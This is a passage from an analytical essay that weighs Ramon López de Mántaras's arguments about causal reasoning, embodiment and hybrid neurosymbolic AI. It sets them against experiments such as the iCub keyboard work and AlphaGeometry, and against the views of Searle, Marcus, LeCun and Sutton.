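In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) placed machine learning on the lowest rung of a "ladder of causation", where a system can only learn which things tend to occur together. On the next rung, a system can predict the effects of actions. On the highest, it can reason counterfactually, about what would have happened if something had been different.

Language models led Pearl to qualify this view. Mackenzie (2023) asked him about ChatGPT and GPT-4 that September in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, two months after López de Mántaras had repeated the claim about symmetrical functions. Pearl replied, as quoted in *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, that he had been forced to reconsider his proof that observational data cannot answer causal questions. He had not considered that the training text might "itself contain causal information", which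 a program could simply cite.

Butkus (2025) distinguishes between receiving data passively and receiving data that contain only passive observations. A language model receives text passively, but that text includes people's accounts of what causes what and what happened when they intervened. Butkus argues that a network trained only to predict might therefore discover mechanisms that stay the same when someone intervenes elsewhere. Wu and Yu, in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, hold that models such as GPT-4 have refuted Pearl's criticism of AI. They still see value in giving an agent a separate engine for causal inference, which is close to what López de Mántaras wants.

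Whether the cock's crow causes the sunrise has been a standard example for decades, so a model that answers correctly may only be repeating what it has read. Unfamiliar cases are a better test. In *The Illusion of What If*, leading models made errors when reasoning about hypothetical changes. These errors are good evidence that the models' causal reasoning is unreliable, but they do not support the stronger claim that deep learning cannot represent causal direction at all.

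AI agents also depend less on other people's descriptions. An agent that changes one line of a program, runs it and compares the results has carried out an intervention. It may still draw the wrong conclusion, but it is no longer limited to observing correlations.

### Learning causes by touch

López de Mántaras's group studied learning through action with an iCub, a humanoid robot about the size of a small child. According to IIIA-CSIC, the work was part of Arturo Ribes's doctoral research, which López de Mántaras supervised. López de Mántaras describes the finger positions the robot tried on a virtual keyboard as causes and the resulting notes as effects. After learning these relations, the robot could reliably play sequences of notes.

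Ribes, Cerquides and colleagues (2016) used active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to try, in *Active Learning of Object and Body Models with Time Constraints*. A related paper, *Where is my keyboard?* (Ribes, Cerquides and colleagues, 2015), dealt with what happens when the robot's knowledge goes out of date. The researchers moved the object the robot was using, and the robot recovered by adapting what it had already learned.

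The experiment removes the ambiguity in the cock's table. If the robot chooses a finger position and a note follows, the note cannot have caused the choice. But the causal problem was small, and the effect was immediate. The keyboard was also virtual, so a program with no body could in principle have sent it the same positions and received the same notes. The robot learned about causes because it could act, and its body was only one possible way to act.

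Another of his examples fits his argument less well. The Bankinter report describes PLATO, a DeepMind system inspired by child psychology that learns basic physical relations from videos. It inferred that objects persist without being given labelled examples. López de Mántaras presents PLATO as support for embodied AI, but PLATO only watches videos, so it is better evidence that a machine can learn some physical common sense without a body.

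In the OpenMind essay, he argues more generally that intelligence needs a body, because the body determines how an agent can interact with its surroundings and these interactions shape its mental abilities. He draws on the psychologist Jean Piaget, who described how a child's thinking matures in stages, and hopes that robots might develop in a similar way. He concludes that "without a body general intelligence cannot exist". His premises support a weaker claim, that a machine with a different body, or none, would think differently from a person, but such a machine could still have general intelligence. He made the weaker claim himself in 2023, when he wrote that even a very sophisticated AI would always differ from human intelligence.

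López de Mántaras thinks that a robot needs a body, but that it must also build representations from what it senses and reason with them. He favours the later position of the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent needs no internal picture of the world, because the world is its own best model, but he later accepted that many rational decisions require one.

### Loading a dishwasher

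In 2020 López de Mántaras used the example of loading a dishwasher to show how far robots were from having common sense. The robot has to recognise a huge variety of objects, taking the plates and glasses but leaving the napkins, phones, newspapers and scraps of food. Some dirty dishes are hidden under others in the sink. Nobody can list in advance every situation the robot might face, and judging an object's fragility by sight was still an unsolved problem. Learning by trial and error in a real kitchen could break thousands of dishes. A simulated kitchen would have to reproduce the physics of every object, as well as surprises such as a child running in. He wrote that absolutely nobody in AI knew how to solve these problems.

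Robots have since loaded dishwashers. In September 2025 the American company Figure published a video of its humanoid robot doing so under the control of a neural network. A company's video is weak evidence that robots have overcome the difficulties his example illustrated, because it does not show how often the robot drops a glass or whether it could cope with an unfamiliar kitchen.

Research on piano playing helps clarify his objection to simulators. In *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World*, Zeulner, Crämer and colleagues (2025) trained a robot hand in simulation, let it play a real piano, used the results to correct the simulator and then repeated the cycle, so the simulator did not have to be right from the start. The hand learned several simple pieces, including "Ode to Joy", with an average F1 score of 0.881. This score combines the share of pressed keys that were correct with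 the share of correct keys that were pressed, and 1 is perfect.

*GAP* (2026) reduces the amount of real practice needed. It trains the system in simulations with deliberate faults, such as delayed movements, misaligned joints and noisy sensors, so that the system learns to correct its playing when a real hand behaves unexpectedly. In simulated tests, this training cut the practice needed for adaptation by a factor of about 4.4 and also helped with pieces outside the training set.

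These methods weaken his claim that a robot would need either a perfect simulator or a huge number of broken dishes. They also go well beyond the iCub's virtual keyboard. But piano keys do not move around or shatter, and a robot at a piano does not have to decide which objects belong there. The variety of a real kitchen remains the hardest part of his example.

### Whether a body gives symbols meaning

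López de Mántaras holds that without a body, neither the symbols of classical AI nor the internal states of a neural network can mean anything to the machine. A robot could connect its symbols to what its sensors detect, but even loading every dishwasher perfectly would not settle whether those symbols mean anything to it. He credits the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus as one of the first to argue that intelligence needs a body. In 1965 Dreyfus compared the hope of general, strong AI to the alchemists' hope of turning lead into gold. Later, drawing on Martin Heidegger, Dreyfus stressed the body's needs, desires, pleasures and ways of moving. Meeting that standard would take much more than sensors, because a robot with cameras and hands may still have no needs or desires.

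His other philosophical ally, John Searle, is a more awkward one. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used the Chinese room argument against programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate it, the program could answer no, although the story does not say so. Searle argued that a person following rules for Chinese characters could give equally good answers without understanding the story. López de Mántaras's story about Juan and the cash machine tests the same kind of inference, so by Searle's argument, passing it would not show understanding either.

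Searle also considered the proposal that López de Mántaras favours, which Searle called the "robot reply". It puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle answered by imagining the person from the room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters now come from the camera, and some of those the person sends out move the robot's limbs, but the person does not know this and is still only matching shapes to rules. Searle concluded that sensors supply more symbols but no meaning, and that no program is enough for understanding, whatever body it controls. López de Mántaras therefore cannot accept all of Searle's argument and also expect a body to give a computer's symbols meaning.

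The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts how several philosophers have defended the robot reply. Jerry Fodor agreed that running a program is not enough, but argued that the right causal links to the world could give symbols their content. He argued that a man passing notes inside a robot's head is the wrong kind of link, so his failure does not show that every link would fail. Fodor admitted that nobody knew which links were right. Tim Crane suggested that if Searle memorised the rules and began to act among Chinese speakers, he would soon work out what the symbols meant. Stevan Harnad also wanted to ground symbols in sensing and acting, but later argued that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack the feeling of understanding.

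López de Mántaras can keep his position if he agrees with Fodor that meaning depends on causal connections between symbols and the things they refer to. He would then have to give up Searle's reason for denying that the Chinese room understands, and say instead that the room lacks those connections. He made this argument about GPT-4 in 2023, when he wrote that such models have no real-world reference points because they cannot interact with the world.

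But causal connections to the world vary in kind and degree. Some language models now take in pictures, and AI agents change files, run programs and respond to the results. If a camera and a hand can give meaning to a robot's symbols, López de Mántaras needs to explain why these connections give no meaning to an agent's symbols.

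## The hybrid systems he proposes, compared with those of Marcus, LeCun and others

López de Mántaras wants to remedy these weaknesses by joining deep learning to explicit knowledge and reasoning. He lists what such a system would need in his essay for BBVA OpenMind, and he repeated the list almost unchanged in 2023 in his article for Barcelona City Council's magazine:

- languages that represent objects, situations and actions, with their properties and relations, especially cause and effect
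- algorithms that reason with these representations and can solve problems on almost any subject
- learning that continues throughout the system's existence
- an architecture that combines perception, representation, reasoning, action and learning.

In his dishwasher example, the representations would record that glasses are fragile and that dropping a fragile object can break it. A reasoning algorithm would conclude that a glass should not go under a heavy pan. If a plastic cup survived a fall, the robot would revise what it knew about cups. The architecture would have to connect all this to the camera and arm quickly enough for the robot to act.

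He offers no working design that meets these requirements. In both texts he admits that nobody knows how to integrate the parts. He does not explain how a camera image becomes the symbol "glass", or whether the network's output or the rule should take priority when they conflict. Researchers can test particular hybrids, but the proposal is too general for the failure of any one hybrid to count against it.

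He also leaves open how the machine would get its knowledge. The largest attempt to write common sense down by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984. It now holds more than 25 million statements, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025). Given the rules that people love their children and that people smile when they see someone they love, Cyc can infer that seeing your child would make you smile. But such rules have many exceptions, and the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling calls turning common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea". López de Mántaras hopes that robots will acquire much of this knowledge by acting, so that nobody has to write it down. They would still need a way to turn experience into explicit statements, which is part of the integration problem he leaves unsolved.

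### Inspection and energy

Another reason López de Mántaras wants explicit knowledge is that people can inspect it. In 2020 he argued that people trust one another partly because they assume that other minds work like their own. Nobody can assume this about a machine, so he thinks it reasonable to demand more explanation from a machine than from a person. The explanation has to be in terms people understand, so a list of a neural network's calculations would not be enough.

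A rule such as "do not put glasses under pans" meets this demand, but rules are only part of a hybrid system. If the system's network mistakes a glass for a plastic cup, the robot may still break the glass, even though the reasoning that follows is clear. The explanation would usefully show which label the robot used, but not why the network assigned it.

In 2023, López de Mántaras said it was "virtually impossible" to determine how language models work internally, which was too strong. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic identified patterns of activity in one of the company's models that corresponded to recognisable concepts, including the Golden Gate Bridge, and changed the model's answers by strengthening those patterns. These findings do not come close to fully explaining how a model produces an answer. Artur d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, still describes extracting knowledge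 from large language models as "a daunting task, if not impossible".

His energy argument has changed. In the OpenMind essay he warned that energy consumption could become one of the main barriers to AI, but he suggested more efficient hardware as the remedy, such as chips modelled on nerve cells. By 2026, according to Forgenex, he was presenting hybrids as an alternative to generative AI's "unsustainable" energy consumption. He put that consumption at 5 or 10 per cent of a large country's.

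That figure is plausible only if read generously. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly a tenth of US electricity consumption. Generative AI accounted for only part of this, although demand has been growing quickly. If he meant all energy, including fuel for transport and heating, the figure would be far too high for a country the size of the United States.

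The AI researcher Jiayuan Mao built a hybrid system in which a neural network recognises objects and a symbolic algorithm answers questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Mao told Scientific American that a neural network alone would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy, and that the hybrid needed a tenth as many. With a hundredth as many, the hybrid still reached 92 per cent. This large saving in data probably also saves energy in training, but the task is narrow. The result is weak evidence about systems with broad knowledge, because large symbolic databases are slow to search.

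### How AlphaGeometry works

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, is a hybrid system that proves geometry theorems. It divides the work between a language model and a symbolic engine that applies fixed rules of deduction. One example task is to prove that if sides AB and AC of a triangle ABC are equal, the angles at B and C are equal too.

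1. The engine derives everything it can from the given facts, but does not reach the goal.
2. The language model proposes an addition to the diagram, a point D halfway between B and C.
3. The engine now has two smaller triangles, ABD and ACD. AB equals AC, BD equals CD, and the triangles share the side AD. All three pairs of sides match, so the triangles are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal.
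4. In a harder problem, the engine might still be short of the goal. The model would then propose another addition, and the loop would repeat until the engine found a proof or the system ran out of time.

The engine cannot do this alone because there are endless points and lines it might add. The language model has learned which ones tend to help. If it proposes a useless one, this only wastes time, because the engine performs every step of the deduction.

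The engine also supplied the training data. The researchers generated random diagrams, had the engine derive facts about them and traced each fact back to what its proof required. This produced about 100 million theorems with proofs, of which some 9 million needed an added construction. The researchers trained the network on this data, without using any human proofs.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the average gold medallist would have solved 25.9. Its symbolic engine solved 14 alone and 18 with hand-written rules for choosing constructions. The network was therefore better than those rules at choosing constructions, the part of the task that requires judgement. AlphaGeometry 2 later solved 42 of the 50 geometry problems set at the Olympiad from 2000 to 2024, compared with 27 for the original.

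At the 2024 Olympiad, DeepMind paired AlphaGeometry 2 with AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Together they solved four of the six problems, which met the silver-medal standard. A year later, a version of DeepMind's language model Gemini solved five of the six and met the gold-medal standard. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without the geometry engine or Lean.

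AlphaGeometry meets some of López de Mántaras's requirements, since it represents objects explicitly, reasons about them and uses what it has learned. But geometry suits hybrids unusually well because mathematicians had already written down its rules, and nobody has a comparable set of rules for a setting such as a kitchen.

### Marcus and rules that apply to every case

In *The Next Decade in AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2020) explains more precisely than López de Mántaras why a network might need symbols. He describes a simple network trained to copy binary numbers using only even examples, which end in 0. It copies new even numbers correctly but typically turns 1111 into 1110.

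The error comes from the training rule, which leaves a weight unchanged while the neuron that feeds it is at 0. The last input was always 0, so the weights leading from it never changed, while the last output learned to be 0 whatever the other inputs were. A programmer would instead write f(x) = x, where x is a variable that the computer can bind to any number. This function works for odd numbers without needing any odd examples.

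Marcus believes that robust AI needs such operations over variables, and that learning systems should supply much of the knowledge those operations use. His experiment identifies a specific ability to look for, which López de Mántaras's appeal to "understanding" does not. But the experiment is not evidence against deep learning as a whole, because Marcus limits the result to certain kinds of network, and current language models can copy unfamiliar strings of digits.

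The 2020 proposal has three further parts: a large store of abstract and often causal knowledge, methods of reasoning, and what Marcus calls cognitive models, which keep track of particular people and things. Marcus gave GPT-2, a 2019 language model, a story in which someone leaves clothes at the dry cleaner's and has not yet collected them. When asked where the clothes were, GPT-2 answered "at my mom's house". A cognitive model would record where the clothes were and change that record only when somebody moved them. Newer language models answer such questions easily, so GPT-2's failure no longer shows that a separate record is necessary.

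Marcus and López de Mántaras largely agree on what to add to deep learning, but they disagree about whether AI needs a body. Marcus doubts that giving GPT-2 perceptual input would have solved its basic problem, and points out that blind children develop rich models of the world without sight. Blind children still touch and move, so the example is better evidence against needing vision than against needing a body.

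In the 2025 Scientific American article, he presents the dispute over symbols as being settled in his favour, but says that researchers have explored "only a tiny bit" of the possible hybrids.

### Extracting rules from a network

AlphaGeometry keeps its network and its engine separate. d'Avila Garcez, a computer scientist in London, wants knowledge to pass repeatedly between neural and symbolic forms. He summarises his "neurosymbolic cycle" as "learn a little, reason a little, repeat". A program extracts rules from a partly trained network, a reasoning system works out what follows from them, and further training puts the results back into the network.

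Suppose a network has learned from pictures to judge which of two towers of blocks is taller. The program extracts the general rule that if X > Y and Y > Z, then X > Z. This rule covers towers taller than any in the pictures. It also applies to handwritten digits, although nothing in the shape of a 7 shows that it is greater than a 3. A network learning about digits could start with the rule and should need fewer examples.

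López de Mántaras thinks deep learning lacks reliability. Small errors accumulate when a network makes one prediction after another, whereas a logical rule applies in the same way at every step. He says that symbolic rules therefore eliminate the accumulation of errors, but this is true only of errors in applying the rules. Rules can also misdescribe the network or the world, and applying them correctly does not fix that. If each of ten rules holds in 99 per cent of cases, and their exceptions are independent, all ten hold together in only about 90 per cent of cases (0.99¹⁰).

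D'Avila Garcez measures the fidelity of the extracted rules, meaning how closely they match the network, and admits that extraction is the main bottleneck. His examples are small, so the cycle is still far from the broad knowledge that López de Mántaras asks for. D'Avila Garcez does not consider a body necessary for general intelligence.

### LeCun's learned world models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, agrees with much of López de Mántaras's critique but rejects adding hand-built symbols. In an interview with MIT Technology Review after he left Meta to found AMI Labs, he said that language models cannot truly reason or plan because they have no model of the world to predict the consequences of their actions. He argued that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours because the teenager already knows a great deal about how the world behaves.

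LeCun's alternative is an architecture called JEPA, which learns from video. It first turns the video into an abstract representation and makes its predictions there. Much of what happens next in a video is unpredictable, so a system that tried to predict every detail would fail. For a car approaching a junction, the representation might keep the car's position and speed but leave out the movement of leaves on nearby trees. He also plans to train on sound and sensor readings, including the position of a robot's arm.

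According to Scientific American, he has called hybrid approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Backpropagation adjusts each weight by calculating how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. If a rule can only be true or false, a small change usually has no effect, so the calculation doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Logic tensor networks address this by giving statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1. One way to calculate "A and B" is to multiply the two values. If A is 0.8 and B is 0.5, the result is 0.4, and raising B to 0.6 raises the result to 0.48. Backpropagation can use these gradual changes, so the difficulty is real but not an absolute barrier.

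López de Mántaras agrees with LeCun that AI has to learn a model of the world. His texts vary on whether this requires a body. He says it does in the OpenMind essay, but in his 2024 slides he only asked whether it was possible without one. In the abstract for his January lecture, he again stressed interacting with the world through a body (López de Mántaras, 2026). LeCun wants data from the physical world, but a system can learn from other people's videos without having a body of its own.

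| | What deep learning lacks | What to add | Is a body required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| López de Mántaras | Common sense, causal knowledge and understanding | Explicit representations and reasoning, with lifelong learning | Usually yes |
| Marcus | Reliable generalisation beyond the training data | Operations over variables, abstract knowledge, reasoning and cognitive models | No |
| d’Avila Garcez | Reliability and sound reasoning | A repeated exchange of knowledge between networks and logic | No |
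| LeCun (on language models) | A model that predicts the consequences of actions | World models that learn from video and sensors | No, but data from the physical world are |

### The case against adding symbols

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In their award lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, the three concede to critics that deep learning needs too many examples, copes badly with unfamiliar conditions and has only begun to handle deliberate reasoning. They add that scaling alone cannot fix these problems. Like Marcus, they also want networks to manipulate variables.

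But they want networks to do this with vectors, which are lists of numbers, rather than with separate symbols. In a traditional symbolic system, "Tuesday" and "Thursday" are unrelated until somebody states how they are related. In a network, they have similar vectors, so much of what it learns about one automatically applies to the other. Vectors also handle uncertainty well and allow training to adjust the whole system at once. The risk is that similar vectors can also lead a network to confuse things it should keep apart.

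Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, makes a more sweeping objection. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into AI, get a short-term improvement and then lose to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. One of his examples is chess, where programs that searched enormous numbers of moves defeated those that relied more on human strategy. In 2025 he told *Nature* that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

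Sutton's evidence is strongest against building human knowledge of a subject into AI systems, which is the part of López de Mántaras's programme that has worked least well. Sutton's examples do not count against symbols in general, because chess programs search a tree of legal moves, which is a classic symbolic method. Stockfish, the best chess program in 2025, combines this search with a neural network.

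Marcus replied in 2020 that Sutton had taken his examples from closed fields such as games and speech recognition, while common sense is open-ended. This was a good answer when GPT-2 could not keep track of simple facts, such as where someone had left their dry cleaning. Since then, language models have learned a great deal of everyday knowledge by training on more data with more computing power, much as Sutton would have predicted.

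### Whether models that use tools are hybrids

Many language models now write programs, run them and use the results. This helps with tasks such as adding numbers in base 9, where GPT-4 got most of the sums wrong when it had no worked examples. A short program could do them all correctly. Other systems write proofs in Lean and revise them when the checker rejects a step. Python and Lean are symbolic systems, with explicit variables and rules that hold for every case.

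The best argument for calling these systems hybrids is that they rely on two different mechanisms. Marcus made the general point in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, his 2022 reply to an essay by LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning. He argued that whether a system uses symbols is a separate question from how it came to use them, so "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". D’Avila Garcez adds that a network becomes a hybrid when something executes the code it writes, but not merely by running on an ordinary computer or by reading and writing words. LeCun also says that the newest systems are no longer pure language models, and expects the language model to become an "orchestrator" of other components.

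If this is right, the industry has already partly achieved the integration with classical AI that López de Mántaras wants, because the large providers' models now use symbolic tools every day. A language model that coordinates such tools might also solve his integration problem, but it would not meet his demand for continuous learning.

Defenders of scaling can reply that the networks, not the tools, had been the weak point. In 2023, Marcus and Lenat reported a test in which GPT-3 translated a question about touching a blue object on a certain date into Cyc's language. The result looked right but implied that the date was touching the object. Python and formal logic were already available then. The networks have changed most since, learning through larger-scale training to write much better code and to decide when to run it. Gemini's gold-medal performance also supports this view, because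 it did not use the specialised engine that AlphaGeometry had depended on.

The hybrid reading is more convincing for calculation and formal proof. A network may find a proof without Lean, but only Lean's checker guarantees that each step follows. Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. Similarly, a Python program can run without errors and still answer the wrong question.

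The scaling reading is stronger for common sense, because Python and Lean contain no facts about everyday matters such as falling cups, dishes or angry parents. A language model can answer questions about Juan and the cash machine from what it learned in training, without calling any tool. López de Mántaras expected explicit representations to supply this kind of knowledge, but so far most of it has come from the network.
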